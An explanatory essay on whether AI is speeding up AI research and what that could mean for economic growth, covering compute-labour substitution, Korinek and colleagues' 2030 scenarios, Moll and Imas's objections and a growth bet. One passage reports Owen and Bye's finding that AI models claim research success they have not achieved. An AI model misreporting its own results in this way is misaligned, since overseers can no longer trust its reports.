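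The amount of code gives a separate estimate. Anthropic has reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding. If σ between coding and other research work is 1, an eightfold rise in code makes researchers 2.8 times as productive. The figure is 2.7 if σ is 0.5 and 2.6 if σ is 0.3, so it hardly depends on σ. Under the other steps in Cotra's calculation, making researchers 2.7 times as productive would make total progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate with all developers included.

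The same eightfold rise in code also suggests that σ between research tasks is higher than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the economy. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, freeing all their coding time could at most double both, so they would have no use for eight times as much code. An eightfold rise would require coding to be more than 100 times as fast if σ were 0.3, but only 23 times as fast if σ were 0.5.

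This is only a suggestion, because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same function, and people now make small changes they would once have skipped. If half the new code is padding, the useful amount rose only fourfold, and a σ of 0.3 would require coding to be about 16 times as fast, which is more plausible.

### The work that stays human

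AI can already do much of the software engineering in AI research, create datasets, and improve a program's score on a defined measure. It is less clear whether AI can carry out a whole research project, and Epoch AI has begun to test this.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to find a new training technique that would work as well as one in a human-written paper the models had never seen. The human technique had an AI learn from its own previous mistakes. The models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but they achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gains. The test covered only one technique, and most human researchers would also fail to match a particular published success in a given attempt.

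Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A lab that can't trust an AI's account of its own results needs people to check them, and more AI output means more results to check. If every piece of work falls a little short, a person has to search each one for the flaws, and the time saved depends on whether repairing a draft is quicker than starting again. Reviewing could then become the bottleneck even as every other task speeds up.

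The models in the test were not necessarily the best ones inside the laboratories, but their difficulty with invention affects how to read METR's result. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's scores could therefore rise twice as fast without its models getting better twice as fast at open-ended research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

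The weak results on invention make it unlikely that AI already does nearly all software research, which is roughly the condition for a singularity from software alone in the previous section's model. They also fit a two- to fourfold speed-up of researchers better than a tenfold one.

### Researchers and computing power

Even if AI removed every human bottleneck in research, the supply of computing power might still limit progress. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution, between computing power and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They inferred it from how much more computing power the firms used per researcher as computing got cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

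In the baseline version, σ is about 2.6. As computing became much cheaper, the firms bought far more of it per researcher, which suggests that computing and researchers can easily replace each other.

The second version counts experiments at the scale of the largest current models instead of raw computing power. Whitfill and Wu divided each firm's research computing by the size of a frontier training run. These runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so full-scale experiments became more expensive, but the firms did not measurably replace them with researchers. This version gives a σ of about zero.

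The difference matters enormously once AI makes research labour abundant. Suppose labour and computing each account for half of research costs, and computing power stays fixed. Research then speeds up at first by these factors:

| σ between labour and computing | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
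| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is zero, a million highly capable artificial researchers would add nothing without more chips, whereas if it is 2.6, they would hardly need chips.

Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments. If an idea that works on a small model also works on a large one, raw computing power is the right measure and researchers can try far more ideas each year. If many ideas work only at full scale, the number of full-scale experiments is the right measure. The finding that nearly all of the 7,000-fold gain in efficiency since 2012 depended on larger training runs favours the second version, although an idea that helps only large models can still show promise in small ones.

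The estimates are shaky. Three of the four firms did not exist at the start of 2014, so there are at most a few dozen yearly observations, and outsiders have to estimate much of the spending. Besides responding to falling prices, firms bought more computing power because investors gave them more money and researchers discovered that larger models worked better. With this method, either can look like easy substitution, which makes the estimate of 2.6 especially doubtful.

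METR's assessment offers a rough check on σ. If computing power accounts for half of research costs, and AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's software progress by multiplying labour alone, then σ must be at least 0.5, which is well above zero. At any lower value, even unlimited labour could not double the pace. Tripling it would require a σ of at least 0.6. If computing power accounts for three quarters of research costs, even doubling the pace would require at least 0.7.

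But besides adding labour, AI may have made programs run faster on the same chips and helped people choose better experiments, which works like having more computing power. Anthropic may also have devoted more chips to experiments. METR's statement that computing does not explain the acceleration is about training, so it does not rule this out. Either would make the acceleration consistent with a lower σ. The evidence therefore suggests that limited computing power slows research but does not yet stop it, at least while AI labour is perhaps ten times the old amount. At a thousand times the old amount, research would speed up fivefold if σ were 0.7 and thirtyfold if σ were 1, but nobody has data from anywhere near that range.

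### From laboratories to the rest of the economy

Software is unusually easy to automate. A programmer can test a change in minutes, undo it if it fails and send it to every user the same day. The people who adopt the AI often built it, and they need no licence or planning permission. By contrast, an electrician who tries a new method has to visit a house, and may not find out for years that the wiring was unsafe. Davidson assumes in his simulation that firms use AI as soon as it can do a task, and AI laboratories are among the few places where this is nearly true.

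The test is therefore more informative if human judgement holds AI research back than if it doesn't. If human judgement still limits AI research when machines write most of the code, it will probably limit hospitals and building firms for longer. If AI research speeds up greatly, that is much weaker evidence about hospitals, because they lack the quick tests and easy fixes that made the speedup possible. Google DeepMind's result is thus more informative about the wider economy than Anthropic's, even though each covers a single company.

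The shortage of computing power is an exception, since most firms don't need thousands of chips to find out whether an idea works. They can often get more out of their own fixed equipment, such as operating theatres and power stations, by adding labour, so a σ of zero in AI research would not imply a σ of zero in medicine.

Faster AI research could still affect the whole economy by letting AI do other tasks sooner. Suppose that, at the old pace, AI would have raised world output tenfold over twenty years, or 12 percent a year on average. If AI progressed twice as fast and firms kept up, the same rise would take ten years and growth would average 26 percent. But if firms still needed twenty years to build robots, retrain workers and get permits, growth would average 12 percent, as before. Erdil and Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from broad automation, which is a reason to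 expect growth closer to 12 percent.

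## Scenarios for 2030 and the bet against double-digit growth

How fast firms adopt AI also drives the results of the model that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026. Its three scenarios cover the American economy until 2030. In the mildest, growth rises from 2 to 2.4 percent a year. In the most extreme, it reaches 15 percent, although AI takes part in less than half of today's cognitive work and does no physical work. Two other economists replied the same month that double-digit growth is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. One of them has bet $40,000 that growth will stay below 15 percent until the end of 2033.

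### How AI takes over work in the model

The model divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent work in cognitive occupations, such as management, the professions, sales and office work, where AI can take over tasks. The other 38 percent do work such as building, driving and cleaning, which AI does not affect. The division is crude. It puts nurses in the cognitive group, but Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, gives nursing as an example of a job displaced programmers might move into.

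AI's share of the work is the share of tasks it can do multiplied by how often firms use it for them. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues set the share of tasks at 14 percent, based on how people use Anthropic's Claude at work, and the rate of use at 10 percent. AI therefore took part in 1.4 percent of all work, with each task weighted by what employers paid for it in 2024. AI either helps a worker do a task faster or does it alone, in which case the pay for the task goes to the owners of the machines.

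The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, which is higher than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 and lower than Davidson's two thirds. It applies even within one kind of task, so a contract that AI reviews is an imperfect substitute for one that a lawyer reviews. The value comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that other estimates fall both below and above 1.

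AI also needs chips, buildings and other capital. The model assumes that the capital stock grows by an extra 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns, rather than modelling how much people choose to save.

Displaced workers become unemployed and look for jobs in both groups. In normal times, searching outside one's own group is 17 percent as effective as searching inside it, according to data on job changes. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 percent in the middle scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician and many people would be trying to switch at once. Pay for cognitive work also adjusts slowly. Each year it closes half the gap to the wage at which everyone would have a job, and firms lay people off until it reaches that wage.

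Meanwhile, demand for physical work rises. If architects can produce designs faster, more projects go ahead and the country needs more builders.

### The three scenarios

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work in which AI takes part | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of cognitive work in which AI takes part | 0% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
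| Fall in the cost of each such task | – | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Annual growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The scenarios also differ in how much new work AI creates. In the modest scenario, people get one new task for every two that AI automates, which is about the American rate since 1987. In the substantial scenario they get one for every four, and in the extreme scenario they get none.

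Anthropic compares the modest scenario to the effect of the internet. The substantial scenario would already be unusual, since growth in the dot-com boom peaked at 4.7 percent in 1999. In the extreme scenario, pay is 11.5 percent lower in cognitive occupations than it would have been without AI, and 34 percent higher in other occupations. Total labour income hardly changes, and the owners of capital receive nearly all of the increase in output.

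### Why less than half of cognitive work is enough

In the extreme scenario, AI does 43 percent of cognitive work on its own and helps with another 5 percent. The work it does on its own makes up 27 percent of all human work, a smaller share than most of the earlier models require for growth this fast.

The main reason is the speed at which AI takes over work. On the curves that Korinek and colleagues use, AI's share of all work rises from 17 to 30 percent in the year before 2030. In that year, AI takes over about 14 percent of the remaining human work, roughly eight times the average rate that Jones and Tonetti found for machines since 1950.

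Growth this fast could not last if AI's share of the work stayed at 30 percent. In the model, even if AI became infinitely productive at that 30 percent and capital kept pace, output would only double compared with an economy without AI. If AI did all cognitive work infinitely well, output could rise sevenfold, enough for about 13 years of growth at the 2030 rate. If the adoption curves continued, AI's share would rise by 12 percentage points in 2030, nine in 2031 and five in 2032, so growth would probably peak around 2030 and then fall. Robots could prolong the fast growth, but Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030.

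The value of σ makes little difference over this period. If displaced workers could change jobs freely, the extreme scenario would raise output by about 43 percent with σ at 0.5 and about 42 percent with σ at 0.3. The table's figure of 32 percent is lower because many displaced workers are unemployed or stuck in their old occupation. A low σ limits the value of work that has become almost free, but in this scenario AI cuts the cost of its tasks by only about half.

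The supply of capital matters much more. The capital stock is 56 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Since capital is worth about three and a half times yearly output in the model, this means about $66 trillion of additional chips, buildings and equipment in three and a half years. The United States produces a little over $30 trillion a year. The extra output in those years would pay for only a small part of this investment, so Americans would have to cut their consumption drastically or foreigners would have to lend most of the money.

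Korinek and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that most of this capital would be computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two with money from all over the world. They accept that it implies more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly, output is 21 percent higher in 2030, instead of 32 percent. Peak growth would still be in double digits, at around 11 percent if it falls in proportion, but the average wage would be 9 percent lower than without AI.

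Automated research contributes almost nothing, raising the general stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because research still depends on physical work and takes decades to yield benefits. The rapid improvement in AI itself is an assumption rather than a result. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, so it depends on an acceleration in AI research for which the evidence is still mixed.

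### One author, two projections

Charles Jones co-wrote both this model and, with Tonetti, the projection in which growth reaches only about 3 percent by 2080. The two are compatible because they assume different paces of automation. The projection continues the historical pace, while Korinek and colleagues choose a pace for each of their three scenarios, attach no probabilities and say that none of the three can be ruled out today. Because σ makes so little difference before 2030, nearly all of the gap between 3 and 15 percent comes from how fast machines take over tasks.

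Korinek is also an author of the model in which automating 13 percent of tasks can be enough for an explosion. The scenarios leave out most of the feedback loops behind that result, and Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the effect for research is therefore probably too low.

All five authors wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) identifies Korinek as the company's head of transformative AI economic studies, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes Peter McCrory as an Anthropic economist. Jones joined Anthropic's payroll in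 June. The five authors used Claude as a research and writing assistant, and they state that their views are not necessarily the company's.

Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in people expecting AI to transform the economy, though it may have less interest in them expecting 18 percent unemployment among office workers. It put the model online, so readers can at least change the assumptions and see how the results change. Eighteen outside economists commented on a draft, including Tonetti, Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and more than one thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

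### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Ben Moll, another of those reviewers, published a reply with the economist Alex Imas on 9 September, the day the press reported the scenarios. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are optimistic about the technology and think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. But they consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They find 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, which would still roughly double output in 15 years.

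They agree with the proponents that an ordinary textbook growth model produces an explosion once machines replace labour. But they argue that for this to happen in practice, five things must all be true:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People continue to spend heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Somebody can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
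5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

If each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 17 percent. But AI that could automate research would also make fast automation more likely, so the conditions are not independent and the combined chance would be higher.

Double-digit growth for a year or two does not require every condition on the list. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent even though AI leaves 38 percent of jobs untouched and hardly affects technology outside AI. The list better describes what it would take to keep growth that high for a decade or more.

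There is some agreement on why the first condition, adoption, matters. Korinek told Michigan Public that "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it," it will have no economic impact. The extreme scenario requires firms to go from using AI for 10 percent of the tasks it can do to 60 percent in three and a half years. Individuals have taken up chatbots faster than that, but past technologies spread through the economy much more slowly.

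The fourth condition seems the least demanding. Theft moves money between owners and doesn't by itself reduce output. Cyberattacks that shut down factories do reduce it, but if they eliminated the same 5 percent of output every year, they would lower the level of output once and leave later growth unchanged. To hold growth down for years, the damage would have to keep rising as a share of the economy.

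### Will people keep buying what machines make?

The second condition applies the bottleneck argument to consumer demand. Most of the models so far are about whether production can continue without human work, whereas Moll and Imas ask what people will want to buy once machines have made some things very cheap. They mention messy jobs, goods people value because of the human who provides them, and scarce physical inputs, but the condition covers anything consumers want that machines cannot fully produce.

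Measured growth is an average of the growth in each good, weighted by how much people spend on it. Suppose people spend half their money on automated goods and half on the rest. Productivity rises by 30 percent a year in the first group and 1 percent in the second, and prices fall to match. Growth starts at 15.5 percent. What happens next depends on σ, which here measures how easily shoppers replace one group of goods with the other:

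| σ between the two groups of goods | Growth at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 1.5 | 15.5% | 20% | 24% | 28% |

With σ at 0.5, the share of spending on automated goods falls from 50 to 7 percent in twenty years, even though people buy far more of them. Even if machines could do every task in making a shirt, shirts would contribute less and less to growth.

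Rising incomes can have the same effect as falling prices. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that people whose basic needs are satisfied will spend more on the "relational sector", where part of a good's value comes from the person who provides it. Imas compares this to the shift that took 40 percent of American workers off farms. A formula with a constant σ leaves out this effect because it assumes that rich and poor people facing the same prices divide their money the same way. So even if σ is 1, spending could shift away from automated goods as incomes rise.

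In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, Coyle (2026) makes a similar argument from history and criticises the Anthropic scenarios for concentrating on supply. In the mid-19th century, people worked three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century, they worked less than half a second. Yet electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British output, and printing, which put the scribes out of work, is 0.5 percent. As cognitive work becomes cheap, Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way and value to move towards human relationships.

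The figure for electricity is a weaker precedent than it looks because it covers only what power companies earn, not the trains, refrigerators and aluminium that electricity makes possible. Likewise, the revenue of AI companies could shrink to 2 percent of the economy while AI still helped to produce most of what people buy. AI's effect on growth depends on the spending on everything whose production it speeds up.

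Proponents often reply that it is hard to name a good that only humans can provide and that people want enough to spend most of their budgets on it. At the rates in the example, growth stays below 10 percent only if people spend more than two thirds of their money on goods that machines do not improve. Restrepo's AI therapist is a reason to doubt that they would, since many services that now seem to need a person might not. Companies would also have a strong incentive to invent substitutes for whatever became expensive.

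The timing also supports the case for explosive growth. With σ at 0.5, growth in the example stays above 10 percent for about six years before consumers' spending habits reduce it. So this condition limits how long a burst of growth lasts more than whether one happens. It would prevent the burst only if people spent most of their money on human goods from the start.

Nobody knows the value of σ for these purchases. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a discussion with Philip Trammell, Imas said that economists have no data on how consumer demand would respond and called for a "Manhattan Project for data".

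### Who buys the output?

The third condition concerns whether people can afford to buy goods, whatever their tastes. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners of capital, where the workers use nets and ladders to gather the fish and coconuts that everyone eats. If machines took over this work, the workers would have no wages to spend, and the owners could eat only a limited amount themselves. Expecting weak sales, the owners might stop building machines, and output could fall even though the island could produce more than ever.

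Korinek and colleagues say that their model cannot produce a downturn in which layoffs reduce demand and lead to further layoffs. This exclusion matters most in the extreme scenario, where income from capital is 81 percent higher than without AI and income from work only 0.5 percent higher. To keep factories busy, the owners of capital would have to spend or invest almost all of the total gain in income themselves.

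*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, starts from the idea that large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes into investment, because machines that can replace workers keep earning good returns as their number grows. That leaves a smaller share for consumers. AI developers need customers to recoup their research costs, so a shrinking consumer market could deprive them of the returns on innovation.

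Suppose an economy produces 100 and invests 20, which leaves 80 for consumers. Automation then doubles output to 200, and investment rises to 60 percent of it, or 120. Consumers still buy 80, so companies that sell to them are competing for the same amount of money as before and have no more reason to pay for the next invention.

This is awkward for proponents, because the fast growth they predict relies on heavy investment, and any money people invest is money they don't spend on AI products.

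There are two good answers to the worry that developers will have less reason to innovate if consumers' share of the economy falls. First, a smaller share of a much larger economy can still be a larger market. If output rose tenfold while consumers' share fell from 80 to 40 percent, consumers would still buy five times as much as before. Second, developers can also sell to investors. Someone who designs a better chip factory or mining robot gains from an investment boom, and much of the progress that matters for growth comes from inventions like these. The problem is therefore most serious for research aimed at consumers, and early on, when the investment share has jumped but output has not yet risen much.

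### New goods after full automation

All of these arguments seem to fail if machines can eventually make everything people want. Trammell, who wrote the survey of growth models with Korinek, has pointed out that measured growth could be disappointing even then, because AI may also make new goods possible.

In Trammell's example, people value each extra unit of the old goods much less than the last, but value every unit of the new good equally. Once the new good is cheap enough to buy, they spend a growing share of their money on it. If its production improves slowly, it holds back growth as the horn quintet does in Baumol's account, even though producing it requires no human labour.

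Suppose full automation makes the old goods 30 percent easier to produce every year and the new good only 5 percent easier. Before anyone buys the new good, the economy grows at 30 percent a year. Growth falls to 17.5 percent when the new good accounts for half of spending, and to 7.5 percent when it accounts for 90 percent. With preferences like those in Trammell's example, the new good would reach half of spending about 14 years after people first buy it.

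People are better off in this economy than they would be without the new good, since they could have kept buying only the old ones, yet measured growth is slower. Forecasting real output therefore partly means forecasting which goods people will want, and nobody can yet list them.

The argument shows that this is possible, but Trammell would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the direct gain from higher productivity, and notes that the effect could also go the other way, if new goods improve faster than old ones. One objection is that if people could have made a new good in small quantities without AI, it would eventually have slowed growth anyway, so the past would still be a fair guide. Trammell answers that an economy growing at 30 percent a year is soon a thousand times larger, and will probably be making things that no smaller economy would ever have made.

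In *Economics of AI*, an Epoch AI interview, Trammell also objects that most discussion of explosive growth relies on one family of models, in which only a lack of research holds technology back. A model with a fixed list of goods cannot produce the effect described here at any value of σ.

### The terms of the bet

Moll had taken a position on this before the reply appeared. On 15 and 16 August 2026, five people agreed on the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The side that expects fast growth wins if American real output per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarterly figure from a year or more before. A quick recovery from a recession therefore would not count, much as under the definition of explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu use.

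| For fast growth | Stake | Against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Ben Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

Official figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis determine the result. The bet is settled as soon as one qualifying quarter appears, or in early 2034 if none does. If a first estimate falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate. They will adjust the payments for inflation. Only humans count as population, even if statisticians later include AI systems. If MacAskill wins, Moll pays the money to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has put money aside, so payment depends on the parties' reputations.

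The odds are four to one, so the bet breaks even at a probability of 20 percent. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen can therefore think such growth is unlikely and still expect to profit. For the bet to be worthwhile, though, they may need to think it somewhat more likely than 20 percent, since they would be paid in a world where everyone is getting rich and an extra $100,000 matters less to them.

The bet also tests a narrower claim than the one the essay makes. If the economy grew by 12 percent a year from 2028 onwards, Moll would win the bet even though the essay's forecast had failed. In the extreme scenario, he would lose $40,000 to Albanie and the others in 2030. Korinek and colleagues report growth in that scenario as 15.4 percent, measured as a change in logarithms, which is 16.6 percent in the ordinary sense, or about 16 percent per person.

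*Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier wager with a higher threshold and a later deadline. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak before 2043. The energy condition would protect Barnett if production exploded but the output statistics hardly showed it, as in Trammell's example.

### How far apart the forecasts are

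Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, collects published forecasts together with their assumptions. One well-known estimate from 2023, by the bank Goldman Sachs, is that generative AI could eventually raise world output by 7 percent over ten years. Moll and Imas cite the collection as evidence that predictions of double-digit growth are common among people in the AI industry. The table converts some of the figures into the size of the economy after ten years:

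| Forecaster | Growth they consider likely or possible | Output after ten years, compared with 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 7% more output in total | 1.07 times |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year | 1.2–1.3 times |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–15% a year | 2.1–3.3 times |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, essayist | 30% a year or more | 11 times or more |

Moll and Imas also cite an even higher forecast from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but it could also mean two doublings in a decade, which would need only 15 percent a year and is within Amodei's range.

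The public's expectations are closer to Moll and Imas's. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They then ran each complete set of answers through the model. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, with the middle half of the results between 3 and 10 percent. The respondents did not forecast growth themselves, and their views of AI varied widely. About 30 percent thought AI saves no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

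Moll and Imas think that people in AI generalise from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy, and that some may be thinking wishfully or be swayed by the elegance of growth theory. Coey instead faults economists for using models with nothing specific to AI in them and concluding that output might be 4 percent higher by 2040. Some evidence fits each criticism, since programmers work in the field that AI has changed most, and seventy years of data come almost entirely from machines that could not write a program.

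Attempts to bring the groups together have had limited success. Fortune reports that in July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter asking policymakers to prepare for an economic change "larger than the Industrial Revolution". The signatories included the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Acemoglu, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. But people who agree on the size of the change can still disagree about growth rates, since the Industrial Revolution took generations.

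Korinek and colleagues hoped that a shared model would narrow the dispute to a few measurable numbers. Moll read the model before publication and still disagreed with its most extreme results, because users cannot set several of the things he doubts, such as consumers' spending and firms' willingness to invest. But the model has made one part of the dispute easier to settle. Its three scenarios have nearly the same output until the end of 2027, but by the start of 2028 AI's share of the work would be about 2 percent in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7.5 percent in the extreme one. With a good survey of what people use AI for at work, researchers could tell the scenarios apart at least a year earlier than they could from growth figures.
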